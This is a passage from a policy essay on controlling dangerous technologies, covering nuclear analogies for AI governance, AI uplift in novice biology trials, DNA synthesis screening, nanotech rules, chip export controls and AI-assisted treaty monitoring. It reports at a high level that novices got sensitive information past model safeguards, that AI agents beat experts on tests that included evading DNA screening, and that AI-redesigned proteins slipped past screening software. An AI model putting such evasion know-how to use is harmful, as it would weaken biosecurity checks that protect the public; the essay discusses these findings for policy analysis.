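Many people who write about governing AI borrow from this history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so and sorted them into four groups.

Some works study the early years of nuclear physics. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, and concludes that an AI developer could not count on secrecy to gain time for safety work at the last minute. Other works study strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A third group covers treaties and institutions, and includes many proposals for an "IAEA for AI". The rest cover domestic safety rules like those for nuclear power stations.

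Critics object that AI is too different for arms control precedents to be useful. AI has applications throughout the economy, unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to find. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI is also progressing faster, and no event has created agreement about its dangers as the destruction of Hiroshima did for the bomb. Even the most popular comparison, between advanced chips and uranium, is imperfect. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and once someone has copied a trained model, controls on the chips that trained it may no longer help.

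Hatz accepts these differences but argues that most of them are reasons only against copying nuclear institutions directly. The comparison can also supply concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and help identify approaches that will probably fail. Differences can be useful for this last purpose, as when someone studies how the IAEA works and finds that its methods would not transfer to software.

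This is a fair reply, but it makes the analogy hard to fault, since both a match and a mismatch count as useful. Her selection also favours the analogy, because she included only works that drew on the nuclear record to make recommendations about AI, and people who thought the exercise pointless were unlikely to appear. Even the writers she reviewed disagree on basic matters. Several doubt that anyone could verify limits on AI as reliably as limits on nuclear weapons, while Baker thinks verification could become about as manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods early.

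The difference between AI and nuclear weapons that is hardest to overcome is what a country can expect to gain by winning. Some nuclear agreements lasted because neither superpower could hope to escape retaliation, so neither gave up a chance of victory by accepting limits. Daley points out that a large enough lead in AI might give one country a lasting advantage, and a leading country that believed this would have little reason to let a rival monitor its progress. The United States was in a similar position in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. It offered to give up its monopoly, but insisted on an order of steps that the Soviet Union would not accept.

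## Whether dangerous uses of biotechnology and nanotechnology can be controlled at the source

Nuclear safeguards work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and few places can make either. Governments could also control other technologies at the source if every dangerous use required buying something that only a few suppliers can make. In biology, the tools have spread to thousands of laboratories, and the best candidate for such a purchase is synthetic DNA. Most nanotechnology requires no comparable purchase. Advanced chips are the exception, because their makers depend on machines that only one company sells.

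### What AI adds for an untrained person

The danger from small groups depends on how many people could succeed at making a weapon, which may be far fewer than the number who can obtain the tools. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). But laboratory work also takes manual skill, which written tests do not measure.

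*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 people had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that stand in for producing a virus. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals do not explain the result.

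Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times as high. There were signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the data were also compatible with a slight harm. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

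Some people took this as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another cause, which was that the models had often given wrong advice. One task began with a choice of materials, which people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. But the notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 41% of those 29 succeeded. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

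Better advice might therefore have made a considerable difference. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had started correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who recognised good advice may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

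AI already makes a much larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

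Models have improved since these studies, though not evenly. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, found that one unreleased model outscored every human expert on a virology test. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many biology tests have become too easy to be informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought most relevant to real risks. But *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked what the laboratory should do next, and the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give.

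AI might help a trained biologist do harm, but trials of novices provide little evidence about this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. These experts are far fewer than novices, but each starts much closer to being able to do harm. Trials of novices could therefore keep finding little effect even as the number of people capable of harm grew.

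Repeating the trial would settle some of this, but the first one took eight weeks, and its results came out about six months after it ended. By the time such results appear, companies have usually released newer models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a larger, fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as high. They evidently thought that a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that stop people from causing an outbreak.

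### The order for DNA

Someone who designs a harmful agent on a computer still needs the physical material, however good the advice they receive. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls DNA synthesis the key chokepoint for this reason. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory with a reason to want it. Companies began screening voluntarily in the late 2000s, after a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks in 2006.

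Comparing DNA orders with known sequences is less reliable once AI can design proteins. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and design software can sometimes find a very different sequence that folds into nearly the same shape. In *The Paraphrase Project*, a study published in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available design tools to rewrite proteins of concern, working only on computers, and tested whether the screening software that DNA companies use would detect the results. Thousands of variants passed undetected, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

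The team then worked with the companies to update the software, and the new versions caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Microsoft researchers had described the problem in an internal report in October 2023, and the fix was finished and public within two years, much less time than a treaty usually takes. It relied on a few companies trusting one another with sensitive information, which is possible in a concentrated industry.

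AI is therefore both weakening this control and helping to strengthen it, though the improvement is limited because the updated software still looks for resemblance to something known. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the harder task will be to predict which entirely new proteins would be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median human expert on a set of tests that included evading screening.

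The other weakness is that a customer refused by one company can try another. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and each of these catches nine dangerous orders in ten, a single order has a 72% chance of being stopped. A buyer who tries five suppliers has only a 19% chance of being refused by all of them (0.72⁵).

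Reporting greatly lowers the buyer's chance of success. If suppliers report every refusal straight to the police, and the police act before another company fills the order, the buyer succeeds only when the first supplier fails to catch the order, which happens 28% of the time. A supplier that screens orders but doesn't report refusals protects itself more than the public. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers from knowing which companies would let an order through, since a buyer who knew could go directly to one of them.

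### Who has to screen

The United States issued its strictest DNA screening rules so far on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how they work. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more units of genetic code and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, and flagged orders will go to authorities such as the FBI. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

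The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, which seemed likely to let users make DNA without screening. A machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Older machines are exempt. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s news coverage, reports that manufacturers are only encouraged to buy them back or exchange them. It also quotes the biologists Drew Endy, who doubts whether NIST will get the money for all this work, and Kevin Esvelt, who objects that the threshold leaves shorter pieces of DNA unscreened.

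The policy's largest gap is that it does not directly cover buyers without federal funding. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make up 30% to 40% of the world market. If funded and unfunded customers buy similar amounts, the policy directly covers between 23% and 30% of world purchases. A law that applied to every sale in the American market would cover more, perhaps half of all orders, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell there.

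AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening, with audits and adversarial tests of suppliers. Industry mostly supports mandatory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it in June 2026, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since some competitors save money by not screening. Congress had still not passed a bill by mid-November.

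| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Who must screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded researchers |
| European Union | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of yearly global revenue |
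| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled | Private suppliers, if it passes |
| China | No national policy | Nobody, though large suppliers such as BGI say they follow the industry's standards |

The European proposal is broader than the American policy, but it is part of a large bill covering the whole biotechnology industry. Disputes over other parts of a bill can delay a measure for years, even when few people oppose the measure itself. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reports that ministers were divided over a different part of the European bill in June 2026. New Zealand's bill similarly stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

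The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has done the most of any international body, publishing the first globally negotiated standard for screening in 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. Screening has spread mainly through trade associations and the attraction of the American market, so the countries with the most buyers have set the terms.

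Even universal screening would not block every route. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that people can alter organisms without ordering new DNA, and she would like more spending on vaccines and hospitals. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines prevention with early detection, tracing of attackers and recovery. Robots may also make manual skill less of a barrier. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories where machines and AI work around the clock. A laboratory that ran experiments for remote customers could check their requests, which would give governments another point of control if they made such checks mandatory.

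### Drexler's assemblers

Nanotechnology once seemed likely to produce a worse version of the same problem. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler forecast "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build almost anything by positioning atoms. Some could copy themselves. In Drexler's example, each machine makes a copy every 1,000 seconds, so one machine becomes more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. If such replicators escaped and could live off ordinary matter, they might consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

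The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the forecast rested on a misunderstanding of chemistry. He argued that a machine handling single atoms would need many "fingers" at once, which would be too fat to fit in the space and would stick to the atoms. Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build according to instructions. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators at all, because fixed factories would be simpler and more efficient. They still thought someone might build a dangerous replicator on purpose.

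Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* forty years ago. Researchers at IBM arranged individual atoms in 1989, and three chemists won the Nobel Prize in 2016 for molecules that move like switches and motors. Neither achievement produced a machine that gathers raw materials and copies itself. Such a machine may still be possible, but governments have had none to inspect or license.

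Drexler proposed in 1981 that designing proteins could be an early step towards molecular manufacturing, and AI has made protein design much easier. Organisms also copy themselves, so if something like his replicators ever becomes a practical danger, it may well come from biology, and its makers may have to order DNA. For now, a separate treaty on molecular assemblers would add little to good controls on DNA synthesis.

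### What nano regulation does

The nanotechnology on the market consists largely of particles and coatings, in products such as sunscreen, paint and tyres. Regulators ask whether these harm the people who use or make them. A substance can behave differently as very small particles, partly because it has more surface area for its weight and partly because the particles can reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot.

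To regulate nanomaterials, officials first have to define them. The European Commission's definition, revised in 2022, covers solid materials in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension, with extra provisions for fibres and thin plates. A powder can therefore qualify even if particles of that size make up very little of its weight. If 60 of every 100 particles are 50 nanometres across and the other 40 are 1,000 nanometres across, the small ones make up only about 0.02% of the weight, because each large particle has 8,000 times the volume of a small one. To identify such a powder as a nanomaterial, a laboratory has to count its particles rather than weigh it.

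Other laws impose duties based on this definition or similar ones. Since 2020, companies that register chemicals in the EU have had to supply specific safety data on any nanoscale forms. Cosmetics makers must put the word "nano" beside nanoscale ingredients on the label. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring after its food safety agency could not rule out that the particles damage DNA.

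The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a multilateral institution, has had real but modest success with the tests behind such decisions. Its members spent years examining about a dozen common nanomaterials, including silver and carbon nanotubes, and adapting standard safety tests to them. Under a system dating from 1981, participating governments must accept one another's data if laboratories followed the agreed methods. A company can then test a material once instead of in every country, and a small regulator gets results it could not have afforded to produce.

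These arrangements were designed for accidents and ordinary exposure. They depend on companies that want to sell their products legally and will submit the required paperwork. They do nothing to stop a government or criminal group from using nanoparticles to deliver a poison, which falls under the weapons conventions. AI mostly adds to the regulators' workload. A laboratory that tunes a new material in nine hours, as the film-growing system did, can produce candidates much faster than anyone can test their effects on lungs, which takes months. Software that predicts toxicity may help, but it must be trained on results from those same slow tests.

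### The machine that only one company makes

Advanced chips also have features measured in nanometres, and here control at the source is much stronger. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest detail it can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and rarely falls much below 0.3. The best older machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, which gives lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Even with an NA of only 0.33, they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

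Producing that light is extremely difficult. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into plasma, which emits the ultraviolet light. Air and glass would absorb it, so it travels through a vacuum between mirrors that the German company Zeiss polishes to almost atomic smoothness. ASML, a Dutch company, spent about two decades developing the system with its suppliers and is the only company that sells it. Buyers also need ASML's engineers to install the machine and keep it running, so a smuggled machine would be even harder to use than to obtain, and smuggling one would already be very hard.

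Governments have taken advantage of this. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most capable AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules on equipment. The American rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology, including chips made in Taiwan.

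Three governments could therefore do what a universal treaty probably could not have done. Countries usually agree on exports of dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members and decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block a decision. The allies acted outside it. Their control over the technology grew while the Arrangement lost importance. This result fits the view that power is moving to a few actors better than it fits the pessimists' or the optimists' account.

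### Smuggled chips and Chinese machines

Finished chips are much easier to move than the machines that make them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for one of the largest data centres of the time, though Nvidia was selling millions.

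In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. The prosecutors allege that the group showed auditors dummy servers in place of those it had shipped on. If that is right, the auditors needed to tell real servers from fakes, much as arms inspectors must with warheads, but had none of the equipment that arms inspectors use.

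The United States has also loosened the controls itself. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip more powerful than any it had allowed into China since the controls began. A government that controls a chokepoint can use it for trade as easily as for security.

China has meanwhile tried to do without foreign machines. In December 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had produced a more advanced generation of phone chips with the older kind of lithography. The method prints a layer in several slightly shifted exposures, which allows finer patterns but costs more and makes errors more likely. The same month, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light, with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype had not yet made a working chip. The official target for doing so was 2028,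 but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

If that forecast is about right, the chokepoint will have lasted a little over ten years from the first Dutch refusal. The controls probably shortened that period by giving China a strong reason to fund a replacement. They may still have been worthwhile for a government that wanted to gain time, but they would be a poor foundation for a permanent agreement.

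AI-aided design affects this control less than the one on DNA. Software can work out better patterns for older chipmaking machines and help engineers get more from a given chip, which helps a country under sanctions, but it does not produce the polished mirrors that the most advanced machines need. Progress in AI itself is the greater threat to the controls. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in two years and fewer than 1,600 in four. Controls on chips can keep a rival behind the leaders, who benefit from the same progress, but they cannot keep the rival from gaining any particular ability for long. This limits their use against models that help with dangerous biology, because such a model is dangerous even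 if its developer is behind the leaders.

### Where the erosion view holds

The pessimists' central premise is that small groups are gaining the means to cause mass harm. The evidence for this is strongest in biology, where AI has clearly made the necessary knowledge easier to obtain. Laboratory skill was still a barrier for novices in 2025, but part of that barrier was due to bad advice from AI models, which newer models give less often. In nanotechnology, the premise has been wrong so far. Joy expected small groups to need only knowledge, but the most consequential nanoscale products come from some of the most expensive factories ever built.

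The complaint that rules arrive too late is well founded for DNA. Twenty years passed between the sale of the smallpox fragment and an American policy with serious penalties, and that policy still doesn't cover a quarter of American customers. Engineers updated the screening software much faster, so the delay was mainly in legislation. Governments had the advantage of acting on chips while the technology was still concentrated, but DNA synthesis has been getting less concentrated since the first benchtop synthesisers went on sale.

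The worry about threats that combine several fields is partly justified. A DNA screener can stop an attack without understanding the AI that planned it. But screening software had to change once protein design improved, and the people who changed it understood both protein design and screening. An authority that kept the two subjects apart would have found the gap in screening later, or only after someone had exploited it.

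## Whether AI makes violations visible, and whether anyone then acts

People who think technology helps states cooperate expect cheaper monitoring to make states keep their agreements. For that to happen, someone has to notice a violation (detection), work out who is responsible (attribution) and act on it (response). AI helps mostly with detection. How much that achieves varies widely between fishing, methane leaks, a banned industrial gas and nuclear activity.

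### Fishing boats that do not show up

Many ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and anyone can follow them on a public map. But ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* notes that the law does not require every boat to broadcast. A crew can also switch its transmitter off.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, published in *Nature* in 2024, describes a way to count vessels that are not publicly tracked. Researchers collected satellite images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021, including radar images, which show metal hulls at night and through cloud. They used deep-learning models to detect vessels and classify them as fishing or non-fishing, then compared the results with the positions that vessels broadcast. They found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels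 were not publicly tracked, compared with 21–30% of transport and energy vessels. Much of the untracked fishing took place around South Asia, South-East Asia and Africa.

This greatly improved detection, because no staff could have searched five years of images by hand, but it did much less to show who was responsible. A radar image gives a vessel's position and rough length, but not its name, flag or owner. Some of the untracked boats were exempt from broadcasting their positions, and others may have been reporting to their governments through private systems. Researchers can sometimes learn more by combining data from several kinds of satellite. In 2020 a team that included the non-profit Global Fishing Watch did this and showed that more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin had fished in North Korean waters in 2017, apparently in breach of United Nations sanctions.

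To call a boat a violator, someone also has to know the rules for that stretch of sea. Two studies that *Science* published in July 2025 report different levels of fishing in marine protected areas because they cover areas with different rules. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025) reports industrial fishing in 47% of the world's coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024, with 67% of the detected vessels untracked. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025), in *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, found hardly any in areas with those levels of protection. These areas had on average one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres when the satellite passed, about a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters.

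Raynor and colleagues looked only at protected areas that ban industrial fishing. Many others allow it, so a boat that contributes to the 47% may be fishing legally. The low density does not prove that the bans work, because University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, the source of the 47% figure, argues that the effective areas lie where few boats fished to begin with. It also found that the untracked share was about the same inside protected areas as outside, though it rose to 80% in the strictest category. Crews may be hiding there because they are breaking the rules, or the strictest areas may happen to be in regions where few boats broadcast. The untracked vessels it found in the European Union are stronger evidence of wrongdoing, because AIS is compulsory there for boats longer than 15 metres.

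A coastal state that learns of a suspicious boat still has to send a patrol, and the boat may have left by the time it arrives. A country with two patrol vessels gains more from knowing where to send them than a country with fifty, but it still needs fuel and crews. Acting against ships in port is cheaper. Under a 2009 agreement on port controls, members can refuse entry to ships they have good reason to suspect of illegal fishing, but they need the ship's name to do so. On the high seas, enforcement falls mainly to the country whose flag the ship flies. The treaty on marine life in the high seas, in force since January 2026, lets members create protected areas there but does not change who is responsible for enforcement.

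### When most alarms are false

Software that searches for rare violations can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency watches 10,000 sites, 10 of which are breaking the rules. Its software flags 95% of violators and 2% of compliant sites. On average, it will flag 9.5 violators and about 200 compliant sites, so fewer than one alarm in twenty will be real.

The agency can run another check on every flagged site. The table assumes that each check is as accurate as the first and that its errors are independent of those in the other checks.

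| Number of checks | Violators still flagged | Innocent sites still flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 0.08 | 99% |

A second check removes nearly all the false alarms and misses, on average, only half a violator more. But this depends heavily on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. If half of the 200 innocent sites have some feature, such as an unusual roof, that causes every program trained on similar pictures to flag them wrongly, the second check will still leave about 102 false alarms, and only 8% of the remaining alarms will be real. A second program that checks the same image therefore helps much less than a different sensor, an experienced analyst or a visit.

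The result is also poor because violations are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sites were breaking the rules, 84% of the same software's alarms would be correct after a single check. Automatic alarms are therefore more reliable for common offences than for rare ones such as diverting nuclear material, where a false accusation would also do the most damage.

### Methane from space

Methane traps about 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over twenty years, and a few very large leaks account for much of what escapes. Since 2023 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has sent free warnings about these leaks through its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS). MARS is one of the few AI monitoring systems that an international body runs itself, and UNEP publishes figures on what happens to the warnings.

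The International Energy Agency's guide *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* explains how the system works. UNEP draws on 35 satellites. Some survey wide areas for high concentrations of methane, and others, with pixels about 30 metres across, locate the source. An AI program scans every new image for possible plumes. At least two specialists then review each one independently, checking for cloud and smoke and whether the plume fits the wind direction and the site's history. Analysts compare the location with visual images and ownership records to identify the facility and its operator. The government usually gets an email one to seven days after the satellite pass, and UNEP publishes the observation 30 days later.

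In 2025, researchers led by Stanford University ran the largest test so far of whether satellites can detect methane leaks. They released methane 481 times in the Arizona desert as 11 satellites passed over, and 15 teams independently analysed the images (Heath, 2026, *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test*). In good conditions, the instruments reliably detected leaks of about 50 to 200 kilograms an hour. A press release on the German science news service idw, *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), gives the results by type of instrument. On clear days, sensors designed for methane detected 92–100% of the plumes, adapted instruments 62–88%, and general-purpose land scanners 29–37%.

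AI did worse. According to the release, AI-supported analyses produced "79 percent false alarms" (translated from German), which could mean that 79% of the AI's alarms were false or that AI accounted for 79% of all false alarms. Either way, UNEP has good reason to keep its two specialists. The release adds that the new data could help make the software more reliable.

Leaks are easier to attribute than violations at sea, because wells and pipelines don't move and have known owners. But most estimates of a leak's size were off by up to 50%, although the errors largely cancelled out on average. Such estimates are accurate enough to show an operator where to look, but a court might not accept them as the basis for a per-tonne fine.

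Governments and companies answered only about 12% of UNEP's methane warnings in 2025, even though UNEP counts a warning as answered once someone investigates and reports back, whether or not anyone fixes the leak. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) found that since the system's launch, UNEP had reported more than 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 oil and gas sources in 34 countries. UNEP had received an explanation for just over 170 of these sources, and nearly 25 had been fixed for good. According to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026), the number fixed had risen to 46 by November 2026, which is still only about 3% of the 1,500.

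Governments and companies told UNEP that most plumes came from short events that their permits allow, such as planned maintenance and emergency releases. They have an interest in giving this explanation, and UNEP has heard nothing about nearly nine in ten sources. But the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, many warnings concern releases that break no rule. The number of repairs also greatly understates the importance of some of them. UNEP (2026) reports that a warning in Algeria led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades, with a short-term benefit equal to taking half a million cars off the road.

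Lack of state capacity explains some of the failures to answer UNEP's methane warnings. In countries that have named an official to receive the warnings, nearly a third of sources get an answer, compared with 2% in the 14 countries that have not. Naming an official probably helps, though governments that do so may already have intended to reply. But capacity can't explain why the United States is at the bottom of the list. *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (Baker, 2026) reports that UNEP warned the United States of 350 sources in 2025, more than any other country, and received answers for 2% of them, or about seven. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico answered every warning. Yemen, after more than a decade of civil war, answered nearly all of its warnings, though it may have received very few.

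Warnings may work better when they go straight to companies. In 2026 the non-profit Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices to operators in 13 American states, and about half of the operators replied (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026, *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*). The comparison with UNEP's 2% is rough, because the sites differ and Carbon Mapper partners with California's regulator, which has the only American enforcement scheme that uses methane satellites.

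Elsewhere, methane rules are getting weaker even as sensors improve. At a rally in Texas in October 2026, President Trump announced the end of his predecessor's methane regulations, days after a satellite had found a large plume from nearby wells. The European Parliament voted the same month to postpone the EU's methane rules by three years. Supporters of both decisions cited energy prices, which the war in Iran had made a sensitive subject. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, had said in June that, with leaks now visible, "inaction is not an oversight — it is a choice". The evidence on methane supports the view that politics determines whether anyone acts on detected leaks.

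Satellites also miss much of the leakage. They find the largest leaks, but are less effective at sea, in mountains and over snow. Detecting the rest depends on companies measuring their own emissions. In October UNEP judged that more than half of the world's oil and gas production still lacked credible measurements, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026).

### The return of a banned gas

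Governments responded much better to a violation that scientists found without help from AI. Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Because it destroys ozone, the Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in the United States and colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, although governments were declaring almost no production. Their air measurements, taken at remote stations, showed that someone was releasing the gas but not who.

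Two stations closer to the source, on South Korean and Japanese islands, helped to answer that. They measured the gas many times a day. When a reading jumped, researchers used a model of the winds to work out where the air had been. Science News reports that the researchers traced about half of the illegal emissions to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning charity, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam makers, several of which admitted using the gas.

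These findings led the Chinese government to crack down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. NOAA (2021) reports that global emissions then fell sharply from 2018 to 2019, by about as much as they had risen from 2012 to 2017. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall.

Nobody traced the other half of the increase, mainly because no station was close enough downwind. The Protocol's members have since worked to extend the measurements. Detection was also slow, as the first public report came about five years after the rise began. Better software might have shortened the delay, but it could not have replaced the missing stations.

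China had several reasons to act that oil and gas producers lack. It had already accepted a binding ban and put it into national law. Substitutes for CFC-11 were available, and the offenders were mostly small firms with little political influence. A methane warning, by contrast, often concerns legal emissions from a company that matters to the national budget. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which of these reasons mattered most. But monitoring quality alone does not determine whether anyone acts, since the methane system is much faster and more precise than the monitoring that detected the CFC-11 emissions.

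### Nuclear monitoring

The nuclear agencies use AI mainly to sort material for people to judge. Euratom's tool for sifting surveillance footage is one example. Another is the IAEA's database of open sources, which Krawec (2026) describes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Twice a day it collects news reports, scientific articles, company announcements, social media posts and other material that matches a list of nuclear keywords. AI ranks each item by its likely relevance to safeguards. Analysts, each responsible for particular countries, then confirm or discard the items and correct the labels. They spend five minutes to an hour a day on this.

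The agency does not accuse a state based on the ranking. About once a year, it compares what the state has declared, what the agency's inspectors have found, and all other information, including what other states provide. A state hiding a violation would have to make all three agree. These checks are closer to the independent checks in the table than two programs analysing the same photograph would be.

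The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a network of roughly 300 stations that detects vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The seismic stations constantly pick up earthquakes, mining blasts and noise, and a computer has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. In 2013 the computer scientists Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth described NET-VISA, a program that looks for the set of events that would best explain all the signals together, taking into account which stations detected nothing. It missed about 60% fewer events than the system then in use, but analysts still review the results.

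Seismic data can often distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but not a nuclear explosion from a very large chemical one. Radioactive gases can settle that question if they leak out and the wind carries them to a monitoring station. After North Korea's 2013 test, it took nearly two months for stations to detect these gases. A very small test might also go undetected.

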